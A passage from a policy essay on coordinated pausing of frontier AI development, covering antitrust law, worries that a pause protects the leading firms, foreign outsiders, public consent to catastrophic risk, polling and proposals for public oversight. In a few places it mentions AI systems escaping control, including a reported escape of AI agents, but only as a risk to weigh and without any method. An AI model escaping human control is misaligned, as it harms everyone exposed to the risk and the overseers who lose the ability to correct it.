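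The table covers four versions of the scheme, and its last column gives the antitrust risk in the United States, following *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

| Version | How it works | What deters a breach | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers publish test results and decide for themselves whether to pause | Public pressure | Low |
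| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | Contractual penalties | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with one auditor, which tests all their models and calls the pauses | Monitoring by the auditor, damages for breach | In between |
| Legal requirement | A law requires tests and pauses, and a regulator decides when work resumes | Fines | None |

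Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the least desirable version and eventually want a legal requirement. In the meantime, they favor a mutual auditor that would apply the same tests to all developers and that developers might realistically accept. In 2023 they thought only one organization, the group now called METR, could fill this role.

Developers might trigger a shared pause by falsely declaring a danger. A leader could do this to hold back competitors that were catching up, and a developer that was behind could do it to gain time. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would probably have to take part in the deception. They also warn that developers might keep improving their algorithms during a pause, then make a sudden leap in capabilities once they could use all their computing power again. They acknowledge that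 no empirical evidence yet supports the scheme's expected benefits.

### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons.

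Felstead thinks most cooperation on safety would probably survive an antitrust challenge. Competitors can test each other's models, share accident reports and develop common technical standards at fairly low legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The risk rises if companies also reveal planned prices or release dates, which could help them avoid competing. An agreement on a minimum price to fund safety work would be illegal *per se*, as would a deal in which one developer served businesses and the other served consumers.

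A joint pause is vulnerable to an antitrust challenge because developers would be agreeing to withhold products. The common limit on training that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November seems vulnerable for the same reason. Felstead points out that firm commitments, verification, penalties and other features that would make a pause effective would also help to prove an illegal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

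Safety is an uncertain defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some chance that a court would treat AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not party to any sale. But settling the question in court could take years, and a company's lawyers may want to avoid that.

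Losing such a case could be expensive, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose that 10 million people pay $240 a year for an AI service, and a court finds that a joint pause made it worth 5% less for a year. The customers' losses would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. SB 53's fines are small, so developers could pay far more for keeping a joint pledge than for breaking an individual one.

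*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies largely made their agreement on the day of the essay, when the heads of the other three companies publicly supported the essay. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

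The legal risk may depend largely on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement, since competitors do not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act merely by behaving alike. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce this risk by making their commitments independently and announcing dangerous discoveries without mentioning any plan to pause. But developers that did this would lose much of the assurance a joint pledge is meant to provide.

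### Proposals and the official response

Felstead considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with each other. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also proposes several smaller changes:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to actual losses ($120 million in the example above). The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers.
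- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, could publish guidelines on safety cooperation. The Justice Department could also review a particular plan in advance.

Guidelines would reduce the risk of a federal case, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

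The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on possible new guidance on February 23, 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE, a law and economics research center, proposed protecting collaborations whose members together hold at most 20% of a market, or 25% for research. This protection would probably not cover joint work by the leading AI developers, whose combined share is much larger.

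Officials have been wary of anything broader. Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, as Huamani reports. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown.

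In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert objected that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' "remit and expertise". The agencies do not appear to have issued any guidance or waiver by early December.

Developers face a similar problem in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett warn that even discussing plans to pause could be a violation. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, but only if they leave substantial competition in place, and a pause by every frontier developer might not meet that condition. However, the EU's AI Act already requires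 developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Felstead notes that such rules raise safety standards across the industry, so companies have less need to agree on standards privately.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

"Moat-digging" means building barriers that protect a company from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar accusation in September, which he described as his personal opinion. He said that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

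Investors in startups have long worried about rules that favor large companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They wrote this two years before the slowdown proposals. Their investment firm profits when startups succeed.

Leading companies could gain from a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* argues that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese companies from catching up. A pause could also delay stricter laws and give the leaders time to earn back what they have spent. Suppose three leaders each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If they all stopped for a year, they could save a total of $30 billion and lose few customers to one another. The article also suggests that a pause could give companies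 an excuse for their stalling progress, but this is hard to reconcile with the rapid advances of 2026.

The rules can exempt small companies, as SB 53 mostly does and Amodei's proposed law would, which answers much of the objection about compliance costs. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, and an exemption based on size alone would leave such models uncovered.

Another reply is that the leaders give up the most, though this depends on the kind of pause. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and a year ahead of company C. If all three stop for six months, A keeps its whole lead. If they instead agree not to exceed A's present level for six months, B catches up with A, and C halves its gap with A. A ceiling on capabilities is therefore much harder to explain as self-protection than a freeze on everyone's work. Coordinated pausing could have either effect, depending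 on how broadly developers define "similar" models.

### Telling restraint from self-protection

Outsiders can start to judge whether a pledge protects its makers by asking who loses money from it. A cartel's members profit at their customers' expense. By contrast, when Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos models, it lost business that its competitors could take. Developers in a joint pause could each show good faith by putting the money they saved into safety research. Agreeing to keep their prices down would be legally risky, because even an agreement on maximum prices can be illegal.

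If every AI company had to pay for the same audits under a joint pledge, whatever it built, the burden would fall most heavily on newcomers. But if newcomers were completely exempt, one of them could build the system that the leaders had promised not to build. A fairer pledge would apply the same limit to any developer that reached a given level of capability, so a startup could catch up with the leaders but not go past the limit.

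A company that supports a pause while it is ahead but drops that support once a rival overtakes it may have been defending its lead. It could also have an honest reason, since its restraint might no longer reduce the danger. Outsiders can check pledges in advance for escape clauses, such as OpenAI's exception for when rivals are careless.

OpenAI's older promise to assist a safer project does better on this point, because it would take effect when another project was about to win. But Felstead warns that OpenAI might violate antitrust law by keeping that promise. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would need a competitor's consent to help it, and a court might consider the result an agreement to restrict output.

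A broad, unconditional antitrust exemption would do badly by these standards. It would let the leading developers limit competition without requiring them to give anything up or to keep restraining themselves if they lost the lead.

### Developers outside the agreement

Members of a joint pledge have few lawful ways to put pressure on developers that refuse to join. Alaga and Schuett advise them not to retaliate against outsiders, because this would increase their antitrust risk in the United States. Cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power to developers that ignored a pause, but this would not affect a developer with its own data centers.

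Chinese companies are the most important outsiders. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the fear of China catching up was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to avoid frontier language models for fear of the Communist Party's reaction. The last expectation was wrong, as Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are only months behind the leading American systems.

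If a Chinese developer were eight months behind and kept a steady pace, a three-month pause by its American competitors would reduce the gap to five months. A one-year pause, the shorter of the delays that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, would put the Chinese developer four months ahead. In practice, it might progress more slowly during the pause because it would have fewer new American models and publications to learn from.

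The members could agree to end their pause if an outsider came within three months of them. In this example, that rule would let them pause for five months. But a member that wanted to resume early would have a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress, so someone independent would need to measure it.

Anthropic wants any pause to include developers in several countries. In an essay that Felstead discusses, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Private companies would struggle to arrange that verification across borders without their governments.

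Open-weight models also make a pause harder to enforce. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore say that participants should not release the weights of frontier models. If an outsider published a model with the dangerous capability, a joint pause could no longer keep that capability from the public, but it could still prevent the participants from building something more dangerous.

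Governments have more influence over developers outside a joint pledge because training advanced models requires scarce chips. EconoTimes reports that Amodei's plan includes strict limits on chip exports to companies and countries that do not agree to prioritize safety. These limits could slow outsiders enough to make a longer pause possible, but they would also shield the leaders from competition. Governments could partly answer that objection by offering chips to any developer that accepted the same tests and ceiling as the leaders.

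## People affected by the risks who have not consented

Even a joint pledge by every developer in every country would be an agreement among the people who create the risk. Suppose a developer believes its work carries a 3% chance of letting someone seize permanent power and a 1% chance of producing an AI system that escapes control and kills everyone. It promises to rule out the seizure of power, and succeeds. This satisfies its rivals, who mainly feared domination. They may also tolerate the remaining 1% risk, since they run similar risks themselves and hope to profit from them. But about eight billion other people also bear that risk, and they have not consented to it.

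*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, similarly found that the people most vulnerable to AI differ from those responsible for it. Others are also responsible for the risks the public faces from aircraft and medicines, but the study concludes that voluntary action by AI developers is not enough on its own. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are deciding, without democratic deliberation, how much risk is tolerable. The Seoul commitments fit this description because each signatory sets its own thresholds.

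### Reassurance, consultation and consent

A developer can reassure or consult people about a risk without getting their consent. It reassures them if it leads them to believe that the danger is acceptable, which it can do through an honest account of its precautions or through good advertising. It consults them if it asks what they think, but it can ignore their answers. They consent only if they understand the risk, can refuse it, and would avoid it by refusing. Similarly, a surgeon may reassure a patient by explaining an operation well and consult her about the date, but still needs her permission to operate.

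Using an AI product does not show consent to catastrophic risk, though developers might argue that it does. Philosophers call consent inferred from conduct tacit consent, one of three kinds that Chung and Schiff, in *AI and the Social Contract*, apply to AI governance, along with explicit and hypothetical consent. A customer who cancels her subscription remains exposed to the same catastrophe, so her use of the product shows only that she finds it useful. It doesn't even show that she trusts it. Ipsos (2026) found that majorities in every market it surveyed in APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies, do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, ranging from 52% in Australia to 79% in China.

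### Imposing a risk on other people

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver at least gives them the choice.

Some philosophers reason that if a person has a right not to be killed, she may also have a right not to have others raise her chance of being killed. Sven Ove Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a strict version of this right would forbid anyone from driving in her town. The right must therefore allow some small risks, but it is hard to say which. Robert Nozick pointed out that a tradition that treats stealing a penny as a violation of rights has no obvious basis for ignoring small probabilities of harm.

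On this view, the developer's pledge removes one wrong but does not excuse the other, just as giving up drinking does not entitle a driver to speed. The remaining 1% risk is not trivial either, because the family in the taxi would refuse the same chance of death.

Hansson's partial solution is a fair exchange of risks. A driver may expose other people to danger because they may expose her to the same danger when they drive. More generally, a risk can be acceptable to someone if it belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to her advantage. Very few people can build frontier AI, so the public cannot impose a similar risk in return, and the developer has to justify the 1% risk by its benefits to the people exposed to it. Those benefits must come from the new system, not from models people already have. The pledge helps because a permanent ruler might keep the benefits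 from everyone else. A promise to share profits would help more, though no payment could compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Suppose life without the new system is worth 100 to a person and life with it is worth 110, while either catastrophe is worth 0. John Harsanyi thought people would choose the highest average. The system's average is 0.96 × 110, or 105.6, without the pledge and 0.99 × 110, or 108.9, with the pledge. Both are above 100, so people would accept the system in either case and prefer it with the pledge. John Rawls thought people would choose the society whose worst position is best. If the same rule applies to this gamble, they would refuse the system with or without the pledge, because its worst result is 0 in both cases, and they would have 100 by refusing.

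Hansson doubts that this thought experiment helps with real risks, because real people know much about their own position. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a 1% risk for the chance of a treatment, while her healthy neighbor might refuse the same risk. Relying on hypothetical consent would also let the developer choose the numbers, because the developer would do the calculation.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would let any one person veto any project, so Häggström accepts that medical consent is a poor model. He argues that developers instead need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met. By this standard, a developer lacks the authority to decide that a 1% risk is acceptable, even if the figure is reasonable. An elected legislature could set that limit after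 a public debate, and its decision would also bind the citizens who had opposed it.

Whichever test people prefer, they should apply it to the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction, and calls such a number a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying it to each model separately. If each model carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. If five developers each released three models a year with a 1% risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be about 14%. Every developer could keep a pledge to limit the risk to 1% per model while the public faced a much higher total risk.

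### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

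Few Americans trust companies to deal with the risks of AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, not just developers. A poll of 2,257 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, reported by Common Dreams in December 2025, is more relevant to pledges. Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety".

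The best evidence on voluntary promises comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. They came from online panels that people choose to join, so they may be less representative than a random sample. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a probability-based panel, also suggests support for more regulation. Of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July, 68% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much".

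Support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a different ban, on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to it by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

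Many people seem willing to accept advanced AI under conditions they do not think companies have met. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. A pledge alone could not meet that condition, because it shows at most what a company intends.

### Views from other countries

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and that more of them have already benefited from it. This weakens the claim that people far from Silicon Valley bear only the risks. They still care about those risks, and majorities in almost all the countries surveyed support regulation. According to GZERO Media (2026), the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries,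 including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on regular surveys of people around the world, found that people trust AI tools but distrust the companies that build them. It also found that 58% trust AI chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives, so many people might not feel better protected if politicians, rather than companies, made the decisions.

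Many people still trust their own government to regulate AI. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports a Pew survey of 25 countries from spring 2025. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust in their government to regulate AI. In the United States, 44% expressed trust and 47% expressed little or none.

These surveys can miss the people with the least influence over AI. The 2026 Ipsos survey covered 23,532 adults in 32 countries, but it was online, and Ipsos notes that its Indian sample leans toward richer, urban people. People without internet access could not take part, though a catastrophe would affect them too.

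### Whether pledges raise public trust

Almost the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in Pew's poll, seven months before Amodei's September essay, as in the AP-NORC poll, about two weeks after it. This does not show that the essay had no effect, because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and the July attack on Hugging Face may have increased people's fears while the companies' promises calmed them. Someone could also trust Anthropic more after reading the essay and still think the industry was moving too fast.

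An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could show one group a developer's pledge, a second group the same pledge with outside audits and a penalty, and a third group neither, then ask everyone how much they trust the developer. If 27% of the third group expressed trust, the researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise. They could also tell some participants that the developer had revised an earlier pledge.

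Higher trust would not necessarily be a good result. If an experiment found that people trusted a developer just as much after a vague promise as after one with audits and penalties, it would show that pledges reassure people whether or not those people are safer.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, argues that company heads should not set the pace of frontier AI development. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic did not delay its share offering. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them when they get in its way.

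Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that pay will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns as much will depend on the same funders as the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Like Gyges, he rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. His reason is that bank supervisors are backed by the threat of heavy government fines.

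The law Amodei proposed in November partly addresses Karpf's criticism, because it would put government power behind the evaluators, but it does not address his objection to letting the industry shape its own regulation. Karpf prefers stronger enforcement by existing agencies. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

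One could reply that elected governments have already authorized the companies to proceed. Americans elected a president who opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Congress could have banned frontier development but has not, and California's legislature chose to require safety frameworks instead of a halt. Polls are a poor substitute for elections, because respondents do not have to give anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults also said it was highly important for the government to promote technological innovation.

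This argument shows that the companies are acting lawfully, but it is weaker evidence of consent. Voters choose a candidate for many reasons, and 67% of adults in the same poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About four in ten trusted neither party on the issue, so they may not see voting for the other party as a way to object. SB 53 sets no maximum risk, so California's legislators never decided what chance of catastrophe to accept. The US government also cannot consent for the roughly 96% of the world's population who live in other countries.

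Voters also cannot authorize rules they are not allowed to read. On September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, wrote to Trump about the government's voluntary framework for frontier AI, which gives federal officials access to new models before public release. The groups accepted that some details might have to stay secret but asked the administration to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulators and shut out smaller rivals.

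The Team Human campaign aims to put public pressure directly on governments. Online video creators, who together claim more than 300 million subscribers, ask people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes tracking AI chips and creating an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. It also calls for nobody to build smarter-than-human AI without the public's approval and a scientific consensus that doing so would be safe.

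A petition shows that some people care strongly, but it doesn't measure what the whole public thinks, and the creators' subscribers may not have signed anything. The creators also signed for different reasons. One cited the escape of AI agents in July, another the environment, and a third misinformation. A pledge to slow down might satisfy the first creator but do little for the other two.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose replacing voluntary restraint with criminal law. They write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that their bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

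The bill would stop a developer from abandoning its restraint when competition increased, which no pledge described so far could do. But it defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some existing models arguably do. Its public support is also less certain than the Data for Progress poll suggests, because respondents were judging a summary. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill on September 3, and the poll appeared within a week. Congress has not passed the bill.

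### Giving the public a say

Legislation is the most direct way to turn public opinion into a limit that developers must obey. A law could require each developer to publish its estimate of the risk that would remain if it kept all its pledges, and let a public agency decide whether that risk is acceptable. The agency could also add up the risks from all developers, a total that no single company's pledge can address. But its authority would end at the border, and it would have to rely on estimates that experts dispute.

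A citizens' assembly could advise legislators on where to set the limit. Organizers choose its members by lot to reflect the population, and they hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly on AI could consider questions that polls handle badly, such as whether a 1% risk would be worth accepting for faster medical progress, and whether a pledge against lock-in would change the answer.

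A global assembly could include people national laws leave out. If its 1,000 members reflected the world's population, only about 40 would be American, while India and China would each have more than 170. The Collective Intelligence Project already does something similar on a small scale, and says one of its rounds surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. But developers and governments can ignore the results, so this is consultation. An assembly would come closer to giving consent if a developer promised not to train a system above a certain level of risk without the assembly's approval.

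Affected people could also have a right to enforce a pledge, which they lack under SB 53 and ordinary contracts. A developer could grant this right by stating in its contracts that members of the public may enforce its safety promises. Legislators could grant it by statute, much as the US Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters that violate emission limits.

People put at risk by a broken pledge would have difficulty showing a court that they had been injured. Suppose a breach creates a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, equally likely to be anyone in the world. The breach would cause 1,000 deaths on average, but it would raise any one person's risk of death by only about one in eight million. American federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a judge might find that nobody met this requirement.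 The injury would be obvious after the disaster, but by then a lawsuit could not prevent the deaths.

A better design would let a few independent organizations ask a court to stop a breach of a pledge before anyone was hurt. They would not collect damages, so they would have little reason to sue for profit. A ban on funding from competitors could keep rivals from using the courts to slow each other down. The organizations would need access to evaluators' findings, and the law would have to set minimum pledges so that developers could not avoid lawsuits by promising less.

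### People who have not been born

None of these methods can obtain consent from future generations, although they would live under any values or rulers that AI made permanent. To show how much they could matter, Häggström notes that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Including the 10^16 people who Nick Bostrom estimates could still live on Earth raises the figure to 10 billion. Häggström considers this argument an impractical detour, because people alive today already have sufficient reason to object, and he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers.

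A government could appoint a representative for future people, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. The representative would have to guess what future people would want. They would presumably want to exist and to be able to correct their ancestors' mistakes, which favors pledges against extinction and lock-in. It is much harder to guess whether they would accept a 1% risk today in return for medicines that could save many of them. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also make that choice for them, though a later legislature could repeal it. The alignment researchers who say a small group has no right to decide the future would also object to a small group of representatives whose decisions nobody could reverse.
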